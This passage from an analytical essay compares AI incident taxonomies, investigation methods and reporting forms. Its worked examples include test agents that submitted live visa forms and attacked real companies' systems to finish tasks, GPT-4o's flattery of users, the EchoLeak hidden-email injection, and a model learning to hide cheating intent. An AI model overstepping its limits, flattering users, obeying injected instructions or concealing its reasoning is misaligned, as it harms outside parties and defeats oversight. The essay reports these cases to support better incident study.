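| CSET | Autonomy | Level 1, no simultaneous human oversight | Nobody appears to have watched the runs as they happened |
| CSET | Abnormal conditions | Practice page missing | It failed to load, or the model closed it |
| GMF | Goal | Form-filling, known (new label) | The task was to complete a form |
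| GMF | Technology | Transformer, potential | The usual design for a language model |
| GMF | Technical failure | Unsafe exposure or access, potential | The test left a route to the live site |
| MIT causal | Entity | AI | The model chose to use the live site |
| MIT causal | Intent | Unintentional | Anthropic did not want the submissions |
| MIT causal | Timing | Pre-deployment | A developer, not a customer, was running the model |
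| MIT domain | Subdomain | 7.1 or 7.3 | See below |

CSET's labels show that the department was exposed to harm but suffered little or none. The missing practice page can also go in a field that annotators usually leave blank. But the labels don't record the workaround itself, so a model that emailed a false invoice to a real company during a test could get nearly the same ones.

The instructions for the field on tests in operational conditions also contain a mistake. According to the AI Incident Database's *CSETv1_Annotator-1* page, an annotator should answer "yes" if the developer ran the test in controlled conditions, and "no" if the conditions were controlled. The charts page makes the intended meaning clear, but anyone who followed the instructions literally could not tell which answer to give.

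Of the three, only GMF has room for a technical explanation, and in this case the explanation is a guess. The label "unsafe exposure or access" would lead a developer to look at the test's internet connection. A second annotator could reasonably add "generalization failure", reasoning that training had not prepared the model for a missing page. The two labels suggest different repairs, and public reports don't show which would have worked.

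The MIT timing field is useful because only 22 of the 988 incidents have the label "pre-deployment", so a search for it would return the visa forms with a small group of other early failures. But the label is open to dispute, because Cross describes the model as "non-frontier", which leaves open whether customers were already using it when Anthropic ran the test. The intent field is open to dispute too. Anthropic didn't want the forms submitted, but the model submitted them in pursuit of its task, and an annotator who has just named AI as the cause might call that intentional.

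The choice of subdomain matters most. Subdomain 7.3 covers systems that lack capability or robustness, which fits a model that handled a loading error badly. Subdomain 7.1 covers AI that pursues its own goals in conflict with human ones, which fits a model that put finishing the job ahead of its developer's limits. Of the 261 incidents in domain 7, 253 are in 7.3 and eight are spread across the other four subdomains. The visa forms would therefore be one entry among hundreds of unreliable systems under 7.3, but one of a handful of possible cases of misalignment under 7.1. Anthropic's word "persistence" points towards 7.1, although "its own goals" is a strong phrase for a model trying to complete the form it was given.

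A developer would not find the previous section's sheet, "agent submits a live form in place of a practice form", through any of these labels. The database accepts new taxonomies if they are good and complete enough, so somebody could contribute a numbered list of failure modes as a fourth set of labels. A record would then have a stable number for the event and a revisable one for the kind of failure.

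### Several definitions cause more trouble than several taxonomies

Sidhu and colleagues think disagreement over definitions is a different problem from disagreement over categories. A definition of "incident" determines what people monitor and record and, in law, what they have to report. The OECD's definition and the EU AI Act's definition of a "serious incident" both require harm that has occurred. The AI Incident Database also includes near harm. California's SB 53 includes some cases without any injury, such as a model deceiving its developer to get around controls in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. A company subject to both the EU AI Act and SB 53 can't choose which definition to follow, so someone will eventually have to reconcile them.

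Taxonomies can coexist because people use them for different purposes. An insurer can look up financial losses under CSET while an engineer looks up failure causes under GMF, and neither needs the other to switch taxonomies. Sidhu and colleagues group GMF with the MIT causal taxonomy as describing why an incident happened, and CSET with the MIT domain taxonomy as describing what harm it did.

The MIT domains don't fit that division neatly. "Lack of capability or robustness" is closer to a reason for failure than to a harm, and "malicious actors and misuse" describes what people did with the system. Two taxonomies that overlap like this can produce conflicting answers to the same question, and readers will want to know which is right.

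The larger difficulty is that laws attach duties to categories as well as to definitions. Under the EU AI Act, a company has two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, ten days to report a death and 15 days to report other serious incidents. Two lawyers who put the same event in different harm categories would give the company different deadlines. Sidhu and colleagues are right about a research database, where a disputed label slows a reader down, but their argument does not apply to a regulator's form, on which somebody has to settle the category.

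### Unlabelled incidents

No taxonomy covers the whole database. The first CSET taxonomy covered it in 2021, when there were few incidents, but it does not cover all those added since. CSET applied its second version to nearly 300 incidents between June 2022 and June 2024 and then stopped. That is about 12 a month, roughly half the average rate at which editors have added incidents since the database launched. When Pittaras and McGregor described GMF in 2023, experts had tried it on only about the first 12% of the database. Even the automatic MIT labels cover only 988 incidents, while 1,697 incident numbers were in use by September 2026.

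Such gaps weaken the case for several taxonomies, because readers can compare classifications only when an incident has more than one. The gaps can also mislead a developer who searches for a GMF failure cause, finds nothing and concludes that the failure is rare, when nobody has labelled the relevant incidents. Software can make up for the shortage of people to label incidents, but its labels may be wrong.

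### Reports without causes

News stories are a poor source for technical analysis. About half of the first GMF labels were marked only as "potential", and CSET told its annotators to expect to enter "unclear" for a system's tools and methods. The first detailed news of the visa forms, from Curi and colleagues, gave the number of applications and the months but didn't mention a practice page. Someone labelling the event that evening could have recorded what the State Department received, but almost nothing about the cause.

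Developers know more, but they have reason to keep quiet. McGregor wrote in 2026 that a frank written account of what caused a harm could become evidence against the company in court. He had wanted companies and governments to build a shared pool of incident records, but after eight years it had not materialised as he had hoped.

This objection applies to failure-mode sheets too, since a sheet's author also has to fill in the cause. An event record is better suited to unknown causes, because an editor can leave the cause open, add a fuller report when one appears and let annotators change "potential" to "known". A wrong cause on a shared sheet would have reached every audit and safety card that cited it before anyone corrected it.

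### Categories that go out of date

GMF's most common labels are dated. On the AI Incident Database's *GMF* page, the leading goals are autonomous driving, with 37 incidents, and face recognition, with 24. The leading known technologies are visual object detection, image segmentation and convolutional neural networks, all used mainly for images. Transformers, the design behind today's language models, appear near the top only among the "potential" technologies.

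Sidhu and colleagues warn that a technology-based taxonomy from before transformers would now put most incidents under "other". GMF avoids this problem because annotators can invent labels. But a new label such as "browser agent" would be missing from incidents labeled before it was invented, unless annotators went back and added it. A chart of browser-agent failures by year would then partly reflect when the label came into use.

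Categories of harm last longer, since a broken arm is the same injury whatever technology caused it. They still need additions, and MIT's *AI Incident Tracker* has kept ten categories based on CSET's and added three, including psychological harm. If a database keeps the original reports, annotators can still relabel incidents when they have better categories. They could reread the articles on the visa forms and reclassify the case, for example, but they couldn't identify a cause that the articles left out.

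## The case for investigating the whole system instead of naming failure modes

A label can leave out causes that investigators already know. In 2026 several Claude models attacked real organisations during cybersecurity tests. The OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), an entry in its incident monitor, classes this as a malfunction due to misconfigured test environments. That classification is accurate but doesn't give developers enough information to avoid the same accident.

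IT Brief New Zealand traces the live internet connection to a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, its partner for the tests. The instructions told Claude it was in a simulation without internet access, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*, and the models ran without the safeguards of released products, as is normal in such tests. In one test, the fictional target company had the same name as a real website domain. In four runs of that test, Claude Opus 4.7 struggled to reach the simulated target and broke into the real company's systems instead.

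A different company name or a blocked connection would probably have prevented those four attacks. A sheet called "model attacks a real company during a test" would name the model in its title and list everything else further down, under "conditions for harm". Critics of failure-mode lists think this order is backwards. They think harm often comes from how a model, its tools, its permissions and the people around it interact, so a list of things models do wrong leads developers to repair the model when another repair might be cheaper or more reliable.

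An investigation of the whole system should still examine the model. Anthropic found that Claude tended to disregard or misread evidence that it was on the real internet, and that it was willing to take harmful actions to finish a task. An investigator who stopped at the misunderstanding with Irregular would have missed both problems.

### Khlaaf's objection to borrowed methods

Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, argues that AI researchers have adopted words and methods from safety engineering but not the limits on their use. She takes four definitions from an international software engineering standard. An error is a wrong state of the system or a human action that produces an incorrect result. A fault is the form the error takes in the software. A failure occurs when the system stops doing what it should, or does it outside set limits.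 A failure mode is the form the failure takes.

Suppose a programmer mistypes a refund limit as £5,000 instead of £500. The typing mistake is the error, the wrong number in the code is the fault, a refund of £3,000 is a failure, and "pays more than the limit" is the failure mode. An engineer can trace the failure back to the wrong number and correct it. Engineers usually can't trace a language model's failure to a fault in this way because, as Khlaaf points out, developers design how a model learns but not what it learns. A word like "persistence" can then refer to either the fault or the failure mode.

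She objects more strongly to treating safety as the system doing what its developers intended. A system can meet its specification and still hurt people. For example, police officers reportedly used licence-plate readers to follow women.

Her case against FMEA rests on the difference between random and systematic failures. Hardware engineers measure how often parts wear out or break and use those rates to predict failures. Software doesn't wear out. If two parts of a program can change the same number at the same moment, the program goes wrong whenever they do, until somebody changes the design. Engineers using FMEA also examine parts one at a time, so they can miss problems that arise only when the parts work together.

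Repairs that work for hardware may not work for language models. A second hydraulic channel makes an aircraft's brakes safer because two seals seldom fail at once. But if a second copy of the same language model is added to approve the first copy's forms, it could well make the same mistake for the same reason. Language models vary from run to run, so an auditor can sensibly report 6 failures in 200 runs. But that 3% rate depends on the prompts and tools in the test, and a customer who connects the model to a different tool may see a very different rate.

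Khlaaf proposes that assessors begin with an "operational design domain", a description of the conditions in which a system is meant to work. The idea comes from self-driving cars, which may be safe on a motorway in clear weather but not in a city or in snow. Her version for AI covers the application, the people involved, the routes by which harm can arise (such as training data or the user interface), protected characteristics such as age and race, and the organisation's assets. Anyone using a general-purpose model would need a separate risk assessment for each intended use.

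That would be a lot of assessments for a chatbot that millions of people use for any purpose they like. Khlaaf also rates each hazard by multiplying its probability by its severity, although she argues that nobody can yet quantify new kinds of AI failure the way engineers quantify failures in control systems. She argues from engineering practice and does not test whether teams using FMEA miss more AI hazards than other teams. She accepts FMEA for component defects as one part of a wider assessment, so her argument is mainly against using it alone.

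### System-theoretic process analysis

Khlaaf recommends system-theoretic process analysis (STPA), among other methods, for studying interactions. An STPA team starts with the losses it wants to prevent and asks how the system's controls could allow them, even if every part works.

Suppose a pharmacy has an AI agent that checks the stock record every hour and orders a box of a medicine if fewer than 20 doses are left. Boxes arrive the next morning, and the record doesn't count them until a pharmacist scans them in. One day the record drops to 19 just before noon. The agent orders a box at noon and another at each check until the last one at 5 p.m. Six boxes arrive, even though the record was correct, the agent followed its rule and the supplier delivered on time.

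Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2022), in *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm*, describe STPA in four steps, which would go like this for the pharmacy:

1. The team defines the purpose of the analysis by listing the people affected, what they value and what they could lose. Patients could miss doses, and the owner could pay for medicine that expires. The hazards are too little stock and too much.
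2. The team draws the control structure, which shows who or what gives orders to whom and what information comes back. The pharmacist sets the agent's rule, the agent sends orders to the supplier, and the stock record tells the agent how many doses are on the shelf.
3. The team goes through each control action and asks when it would be unsafe to take it, to leave it out or to take it at the wrong time. An order is unsafe if an earlier one is still on its way. Not ordering is unsafe when stock is low, and so is ordering after the supplier's deadline.
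4. The team works out how each unsafe action could come about. The agent orders twice because nothing tells it about boxes that are on their way.

| | FMEA | STPA |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | What each part has to do | Losses to prevent |
| Typical entry | Stock record shows too few doses | Agent orders while another box is on its way |
| Cause | Pharmacist miscounts | Agent cannot see outstanding orders |
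| Repair | Count the shelf every week | Show the agent outstanding orders |
| Ranking | Severity, occurrence and detection | None built in |

A good FMEA team might also find the problem, since one of the standard FMEA questions is whether a function could happen too much. But the team would then look for a defective part to enter as the cause, and there isn't one. On the other hand, STPA does not estimate likelihood, so a team that finds 50 unsafe actions needs another way to decide which to deal with first.

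Rismani and colleagues asked 30 people who manage the social and ethical risks of machine learning at six companies what they thought of FMEA and STPA. Participants strongly agreed that either method would give useful structure to work that was often improvised. They noticed that FMEA gave them no systematic way to think about how people and a system affect each other, and one researcher said a large model's functions are hard to list because they have no clear boundaries. Many liked STPA because it begins with the people affected and what they could lose.

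Participants also expected STPA to be harder to adopt. It needs more coordination between teams, its terms were unfamiliar, and they wanted concrete evidence that it worked before trying it. Some didn't know where the control diagram should end, for example when the harm is to the environment. An ethicist warned that modeling social life as control loops means relying on proxies that will fall short.

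These are first impressions. The interviewer explained each method in about five minutes, using a car tyre as the example for FMEA and a new surgical technique for STPA, and then discussed it for ten. Nobody analysed a real system, and there was too little time to get proper feedback on STPA's last step. The interviews date from summer 2022, before companies widely used AI agents.

### A framework for incidents involving agents

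*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) offers a method for working out what went wrong in an incident. It sorts possible causes into three groups.

System factors are development choices that stay the same wherever people use the agent. They are the training data and feedback, the learning methods, the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), and the scaffolding, which is the code that connects the model to users and tools. Contextual factors are the task, the tools and the available information in a particular use. Cognitive errors are flaws in what the agent did, and Ezell and colleagues divide them into errors of observation, understanding, decision-making and action. They use these words to classify behaviour, without assuming that an agent has a human-like mind.

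A single cause may not explain a failure. In April 2025, for example, an update to OpenAI's GPT-4o made the model flatter its users. OpenAI thought that several training changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own, might together have caused this. A developer who filled in a sheet on flattery with one cause per row could have tested each change, found nothing wrong and released the same combination again.

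Giving a flaw a shared identifier doesn't establish what caused it. EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, let attackers extract confidential data by sending an email with hidden instructions. It was catalogued as CVE-2025-32711 and Microsoft fixed it, but Ezell and colleagues could not tell from the public record whether Copilot had failed to distinguish the hidden text from a user's request or had distinguished them and followed the hidden text anyway. Without that information, outsiders can't judge whether the fix would stop a differently worded email.

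To settle such questions an investigator needs three kinds of record:

- **Activity logs:** the prompts, the outside information the model received, its written reasoning, its actions, and what went in and out of each piece of scaffolding, all with times.
- **System documentation and access:** the exact versions and settings, a log of changes, and, in serious cases, access to the model to replay the event.
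- **Tool information:** what each tool allowed the agent to do, how the agent got access, and what errors came back.

The written reasoning is the most tempting of these to rely on, but it needs care because it does not always match the process that produced the action. Ezell and colleagues also cite research in which developers penalised a model for reasoning about cheating, and the model learned to hide its intentions.

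### The visa forms again

The explanations below are possibilities that an investigator could check. Only the missing practice page comes from published accounts.

| Factor | Possible explanation | Where to look |
|---|---|---|
| System | Training rewarded finishing more than stopping | Training and feedback records |
| System | Scaffolding sent forms without a check | Scaffolding code and logs |
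| Contextual | Practice page failed to load, or the model closed it | Browser log |
| Contextual | Instructions did not cover a missing page | Full prompt |
| Observation | Model overlooked the live site's address | Pages it received, reasoning |
| Understanding | Model took the live site for part of the test | Reasoning |
| Decision-making | Model knew the site was real and submitted anyway | Reasoning |

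The last three rows would all fit under "agent submits a live form in place of a practice form", but they need different fixes. Clearer labels on practice pages might help if the model confused the two sites, but would not help if it knew the difference.

A log of changes could also help explain why the State Department received one application in May and 19 in August. Anthropic may have changed the model or the test, or run the test more often. If only the number of runs changed, the model was no more likely to fail in any one run in August than in May.

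The table has no row for the organisation because the framework has no group for it. This omission is strange, since Ezell and colleagues model their framework on an aviation scheme that covers both organisational influences and unsafe supervision. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that later reviews of transcripts revealed the wider pattern. An investigator should ask whose job it was to read those transcripts in May.

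Anthropic could go back to May because it still had the records. According to Ezell and colleagues, in 2025 it kept customers' inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and some approved customers could arrange for it to keep nothing. If a customer's agent had filed a false form in May and nobody had noticed until late September, the log might have been gone.

### Slow investigations and the need for shared terms

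Full investigations take time. Anthropic has agreed to let METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, investigate the cybersecurity incidents for an initial eight weeks, with access to transcripts and to staff who are allowed to share confidential information. One agreement doesn't show how long investigations usually take, but a team working at that pace would finish six or seven a year. The AI Incident Database has added about two dozen incidents a month since its launch, and most of the companies involved have not invited outside investigators.

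Ezell and colleagues acknowledge several obstacles: there is no secure channel for sharing sensitive records, liability law is unclear, and the regulators who could see the evidence may lack the expertise to interpret it. Some people propose making independent investigations mandatory, which would give investigators access but would not increase their number.

Other developers also need to be able to search and compare finished investigations. Sidhu and colleagues want organisations to preserve both technical context, such as permissions, and organisational context, such as who approved a change. They also find that inconsistent definitions and reporting make incidents hard to compare. If each report used its own vocabulary, a developer would have to read them all, even if every report were excellent.

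The critics of failure-mode lists use lists themselves. The aviation scheme is a taxonomy, and Ezell and colleagues end with an inventory of named causes such as "conflicting task instructions". They also repeat an example from Paeth and colleagues of two crashes involving the same self-driving vehicle, one after unexpected braking and the other after a misread stop sign. A coarse taxonomy could put both under "vehicle collision" and assign them the same technical cause. This example supports using more detailed labels but gives little reason to abandon labels altogether.

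### What would stay on the sheet

Investigators would still want much of the earlier sheet for the visa forms, including the evidence, the conditions for harm, the test, the method of detection and the safeguards. The row on where the failure can arise would become more important, because Khlaaf's argument implies that a result from one setting may not hold in another. Anyone reporting a probability would have to name the tools, permissions and kinds of input it depends on.

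The sheet would have to replace its single row for a cause with a list of contributing factors, including organisational ones, each marked as established, suspected or ruled out, with a link to the investigation. The title could describe the unsafe arrangement, for example "test agent can submit forms to live sites without approval". A developer can look for that arrangement before any model has misbehaved.

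The sheet would also need to list who is responsible for each safeguard. A row listing the company responsible for checking the internet connection might have exposed the misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular before the tests began.

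## How much information a report needs

The first person to notice an AI failure can rarely supply the records an investigator wants. A user sees the screen but not the system's logs, and a clerk who receives an odd form may not know that an AI system sent it. A long reporting form will discourage these people from reporting, but a short one may give whoever reads the report too little information to act.

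The right length for a report depends on what the reader wants to do with it. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) puts the policy goal first among seven choices in designing a reporting system. Sidhu and colleagues think the existing forms differ because people have not agreed on what reports are for.

### Triage, causes and comparison

Suppose a hospital's chatbot tells a patient to take twice the normal dose of a medicine, and she reports it. Whoever opens her report has to triage it, which means deciding how urgent the problem is and who should deal with it. They need to know which chatbot gave the advice, what it wrote, whether anyone took the double dose and whether the chatbot is still giving the same answer. The patient can supply most of this in a few minutes. She doesn't need to know which company's model the hospital uses, because the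 hospital can look that up.

To find the cause, an engineer needs the whole conversation, the exact model version, the chatbot's standing instructions and any documents it used. The patient can't tell whether the chatbot misread a correct leaflet or repeated a misprint in one. She can help most by giving the time of the conversation, so that the engineer can find the log before somebody deletes it.

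A researcher comparing many cases needs less information about each one, but needs it in the same form every time. A count of failures means little without the number of uses. For example, 12 wrong doses in 4,000 answers (0.3%) is a better record than 5 in 500 (1%).

Automatic monitoring reduces the need for reports from people like the patient but doesn't remove it. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents.

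### Four forms compared

CSET's list of components is mainly for companies that have to report by law. In *AI Incidents*, Dixon and Frase (2025) group the components under nine headings, from the type of event to its ethical impact. They propose that companies attach the system card, the model card and a datasheet on the training data, because databases that rely on news reports contain little technical detail. Members of the public would fill in a shorter form about the incident, the system and the circumstances. Companies would report near misses, such as a self-driving car running a stop sign at an empty junction, but would not have to report unsafe conditions that have not yet led to an event.

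The OECD's framework, set out in *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025), is for anyone who wants to report an incident. The framework started from 88 criteria in four sources: the AI Incident Database and the OECD's own incident monitor, product-recall portal and AI classification system. It keeps the ten that appeared in at least three of the sources and adds 19 to fill gaps. This method favours fields that people already manage to fill in, which are not always the fields that people need.

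Only seven of the 29 criteria are compulsory: a title, a description, the AI system's relation to the incident, details of the submitter, supporting material, severity and type of harm. The date, the country, the system's name and its developer are optional, so a report on the double dose could be complete without the name of the chatbot or the month. Perset and colleagues want to let people report even if they know little, but a compulsory field with an "unknown" option would also allow that. They let anyone who builds a reporting page on the framework make more fields compulsory.

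The European Commission has produced two templates for reporting serious incidents. One is for general-purpose models that EU law treats as a systemic risk. Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models* (2025) lists it as adopted on 4 November 2025, with fields that follow the EU's code of practice for such models. The other, released as a draft on 26 September 2025, is for systems used for purposes that the law treats as high-risk, such as recruitment. The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) invited comments until 7 November.

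The table below uses the European Commission's high-risk draft, *Incident Report for Serious Incidents under the AI Act (High-risk AI systems)* (2025). The last column covers FLARE-AI, a form for reporting flaws in any AI system. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues designed it after studying 12 other forms (*FLARE-AI*, 2026).

| | CSET, by Dixon and Frase | OECD, by Perset and colleagues | European Commission draft | FLARE-AI, by Longpre and colleagues |
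|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Companies; the public on a shorter form | Anyone | Mainly the provider | Anyone |
| Compulsory fields | All, in a mandatory scheme | 7 of 29 | Not marked | 6 of 17 to 30 |
| Dates | First and last known incidents | First known occurrence (optional) | Start and end, detection, awareness that the incident is reportable, submission, next report | Timestamp |
| System identity | System card, model card, datasheet | Name, version, developer or deployer (all optional) | EU registration number, name, model, serial and batch numbers, software and firmware versions | System, with an "unknown" option |
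| Cause | Technical factors and other factors, separately | Relation to the incident, such as direct cause or human error; optional boxes for training data, model and interacting systems | Likely cause at first, root causes in the final report | Responsible factors (optional) |
| Impact | Seven types of harm, seven severity factors | Type and severity; optional counts of deaths, injuries and losses | Legal class of incident; number of users affected | Type of harm; separate severity for individuals and society |
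| Afterwards | Incident response | Action taken, steps to reproduce | Repairs, further investigation, whether the risk assessment still holds | Steps to reproduce, plans to publish |

The Commission's draft has the most date fields but does not define them. Sidhu and colleagues point out that an end date could be the day somebody fixed the system or the day the harm stopped. For the visa forms, these two dates would differ, because the last applications arrived weeks before Anthropic discovered the problem. The draft's field for the "date and time" of detection has room only for a date, but an engineer searching the logs of a busy chatbot would want the hour. FLARE-AI's published sample has an exact time, but it is the time somebody created the report.

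**System identity.** Serial numbers and firmware versions make sense for a hospital scanner but have little to do with a website chatbot. The draft also calls the provider the "manufacturer" in one place, so it probably derives from a form for physical products. AI developers told Longpre and colleagues that a model's name is not enough either. Claude, for example, comes in several families, versions and modes, and people use it through Anthropic's website, its API or other companies' products. CSET suggests attaching the model card, which would give an engineer plenty of background but would be identical for two hospitals that use the same model with different leaflets.

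**Cause.** The OECD's compulsory question about the system's relation to the incident is hard for an outsider to answer. The patient would have to choose between "direct cause" and "contributing factor", and the answer may depend on whether the leaflet had a misprint. The Commission's approach is more realistic, because providers give a likely cause at first and the root causes in the final report. Its weakness is that companies investigate themselves. Dixon and Frase would rather have significant incidents investigated by an independent agency, like the one that investigates American plane crashes.

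Companies may also be reluctant to put a suspected cause in writing. The Commission's draft ends with a statement that submitting the report is not a conclusion that the system failed or caused the incident. According to *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, a note by the law firm act legal, reporting under the general-purpose template is not an admission of wrongdoing either. These statements may reduce the reluctance a little, but a cautious lawyer will still want to review the description before the company submits it.

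**Impact.** The Commission's draft has a field for the number of users affected. It would miss the visa forms, because the State Department was not using Claude and the correct entry would be zero. CSET's list covers people who were not users, but Dixon and Frase confusingly define one of its severity factors, "exposed population size", as an estimate of the people adversely affected. A chatbot might expose 4,000 patients to a risk of bad advice and harm 12 of them, and anyone comparing hospitals needs both numbers.

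### What 12 reporting systems collect

Longpre and colleagues surveyed 12 systems, including forms from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI (which has two), three security organisations and several incident databases, as well as the OECD's framework. The number of fields ranges from seven, on OpenAI's form for security flaws, to 53, on a form that MITRE, the organisation behind CVE, runs for attacks on AI systems.

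A longer form can collect fewer kinds of information than a shorter one. Longpre and colleagues also counted the kinds each form collects, such as location, severity or steps to reproduce. MITRE's 53 fields cover 19 kinds, while the OECD's 29 cover 21. OpenAI's seven-field form for security flaws covers 11, while its form for reporting harmful content has 12 to 15 fields and covers eight. A designer who wants a shorter form could therefore start by looking for overlapping fields.

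Longpre and colleagues found five recurring problems. The most basic is that people don't know where to report. Many AI researchers had never heard of the reporting channels at OpenAI and Anthropic, and even more had never heard of the bodies that coordinate repairs to software flaws. They were also unsure what would happen to a report. Only three of the 12 systems accept anonymous reports.

People who find a reporting channel may not know whether it will accept their problem. For example, Google defines four kinds of prompt attack, but its reward programme accepts reports of only three. Each organisation also has its own categories for flaws and harms, so a report written for one is hard to reuse for another.

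The forms also leave out details that recipients need for triage. Besides a model's version and access route, recipients want to know whether the reporter has published the flaw or is about to. A developer may have weeks to fix an unpublished flaw but only hours once it is on social media. Only the forms from Google and the CERT Coordination Center, a security group at Carnegie Mellon University, include this question.

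Recipients rarely pass reports on to everyone affected. This is a particular problem for AI because an attack on one company's model often works on others, so the person who found the attack has to tell each company separately. *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026) estimates that reporting one flaw to a dozen organisations could take a day or more.

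The last problem concerns sexual images of children, including artificial ones. Having or sending such images can be a crime even for someone reporting them, so a form with an upload button and no warning can lead a well-meaning reporter to break the law. Of the 12 systems, only the AI Incident Database's had guidance on this.

### How FLARE-AI works

FLARE-AI builds on earlier work by some of the same researchers. In a 2025 paper, Longpre and colleagues argued for accepting reports of every kind of flaw, and in a trial at the DEF CON hacker conference, hundreds of people looked for flaws in a model. They had to support their reports with statistics, and an independent panel settled disputes.

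Between June and August 2025, Longpre and colleagues consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations. Fourteen were academics, nine worked for AI developers and six for incident databases. The others came from security bodies, safety groups, companies that run reward programmes for finding flaws, and policy organisations. Most were in North America or Europe. The list has no category for ordinary users, although the form is also meant for them.

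Reporters wanted a short form and recipients wanted a detailed one. The designers' compromise was to begin with three yes-or-no questions and show only the fields that fit the answers:

- Has the flaw already caused harm?
- Could someone use it with bad intent?
- Does it involve sexual images of children?

A "yes" to the last question stops the report and brings up directions to the proper authorities. The answers to the other two questions sort reports into four types. A flaw that has caused harm leads to a security incident report if someone could exploit it on purpose, and otherwise to a real-world incident report. A flaw that has not yet caused harm leads to a vulnerability report if someone could exploit it on purpose, and otherwise to a hazard report. The patient who read the double dose, checked the leaflet and took the normal dose would file a hazard report and not have to answer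 questions about attackers.

Six fields are required: an identifier for the reporter, the system, the class of flaw, a description, the types of impact and a timestamp. Reporters can leave out their contact details, so the identifier does not have to be a name. The optional fields, which bring the total to at most 30, include steps to reproduce the flaw, evidence, location, and a session number that lets a developer find the log.

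In response to the experts' comments, the designers added an "unknown" option for the system, since people had been forced to guess. They also split severity into separate ratings for individuals and for society, because a chatbot's flattery may do little harm to one user but serious harm across millions. Academics also doubted that outsiders could tell whether training data or hidden instructions had caused a failure in a closed system.

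The finished report comes in JSON, a text format that labels every value, or in JSON-LD, which also links the labels to published definitions. With those definitions, software at a company or database can identify the affected system and the author, and convert the report to its own format. The designers planned for conversion to the formats of CVE, AVID and the CERT Coordination Center, among others.

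Labels don't make the contents accurate, though. The published sample describes a way to extract hidden parts of OpenAI's models. It labels the affected system GPT-3.5-Turbo, but its description gives results for two other models, ada and babbage, which a search by label would miss. The label also doesn't distinguish between ChatGPT, the API and OpenAI's testing page, the kind of vagueness developers had complained about. The impacts field contains only the word "documented".

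In the last step, the software uses the report's contents to suggest recipients, such as the model's developer, a security body and an incident database. The reporter can change the selection or download the file instead. FLARE-AI does not store a copy by default.

When the team released the demo on 1 July 2026, most of this delivery was not yet working. According to Zhu and colleagues, the demo could send reports directly only to a few organisations that had agreed to take them. For the others, it produced a list of recipients and a file that the reporter had to send. Its directory of 15 reporting channels still helped people who did not know where to report.

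Longpre and colleagues had security researchers use early versions of FLARE-AI to report real flaws they had found, and these trials exposed confusing terms and missing options. The team has not yet measured whether FLARE-AI leads to more reports or quicker repairs. FLARE-AI does not produce reports in any particular regulator's format, so a company with a legal duty to report would still have to fill in the official template.

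### Five principles for reports

Sidhu and colleagues propose that incident reports should be iterative, pragmatic, epistemically transparent, unambiguous and analysable.

"Iterative" means that a reporter marks each report as initial, follow-up or final, and the recipient gives the first report a number that links the later ones to it. The Commission's draft already distinguishes these stages. It also includes an option for a final report that the incident turned out not to be reportable, with a space to explain why.

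"Pragmatic" means an initial report covers only what people can reasonably provide: the system, how somebody was using it, the main types of harm, their rough extent and any suspected causes. Technical detail can come later.

"Epistemically transparent" means that reporters mark their answers as known, estimated or unknown. This matters most for numbers. A blank injury field could mean that nobody was hurt or that nobody checked. A researcher who reads blanks as zeros will make a poorly investigated product look safe.

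"Unambiguous" questions are precise enough for different people to understand in the same way. Sidhu and colleagues suggest replacing a box for "likely causality" with a list of factors to consider, such as data, the model, how people used it and governance failures. They define the end date as the day the system returned to normal. People given a list can end up ticking a cause they only half believe in, so the list sensibly includes "unknown".

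"Analysable" means that software can read the report, so that others can add finer categories later and compare incidents.

Sidhu and colleagues' template does not fully follow their own principles. It requires the model's name and version and has no box for "unknown", but the patient with the hospital chatbot could fill in neither. It also requires a first name and surname, which rules out anonymous reports. That may deter employees from reporting failures at their own company more than technical questions would.

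### A minimum list

The list below is a suggestion based on these forms and on the three uses of a report. The patient could complete all eight fields in the first part without help. "Unknown" should be an acceptable answer to any of them.

| Field in the first report | Why somebody needs it | Hospital chatbot (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| What the system did | To judge the danger now and classify the case later | Advised two tablets when the leaflet says one |
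| Product, and model version if known | To find out who can fix it | The hospital's chatbot; version unknown |
| Date and time, or session number | To find the log before it disappears | 3 March, about 9 p.m., estimated |
| Who was affected, and whether harm followed | To decide how urgent it is | One patient, who took the normal dose; no harm |
| Whether it is still happening, or someone could cause it on purpose | To decide whether to switch something off | Same answer the next morning |
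| Who else knows | To avoid duplicate work and see whether the flaw is public | Her pharmacist; nothing online |
| Evidence, except material that is illegal to hold | To check the report | Screenshot |
| A way to reply | To ask questions | An email address or an anonymous code |

The recipient's software can add the report number and the date of submission. It should also show the warning about illegal images before anyone can upload a file.

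The first part leaves out the cause because triage can go ahead without it. A reporter who has a theory can put it in the description. The first part also leaves out the type of harm, which the OECD and FLARE-AI make compulsory, because the recipient can usually choose the category from what the reporter wrote. This takes the recipient some time, but it means the same staff label every report.

The remaining fields can wait for a follow-up report, which will usually come from the company that runs the system or the one that built the model.

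| Field in a follow-up report | Why somebody needs it | Who can supply it |
|---|---|---|
| Full log, settings, tools and documents consulted | To find the cause | Hospital and model developer |
| Steps to reproduce, with the numbers of attempts and failures | To test whether a repair worked | Engineer or outside researcher |
| Contributing factors, each marked suspected, established or ruled out | To stop others from copying a guess | Investigator |
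| Number of people harmed, number exposed and number of uses | To compare rates | Hospital |
| Taxonomy labels and any failure-mode number | To find similar cases | Database editor |
| Repair, its date and who is responsible for it | To let others copy the repair and check that it lasts | Hospital or developer |

An editor could fill in most of a risk card from these two lists, including the sample output and the people at risk.

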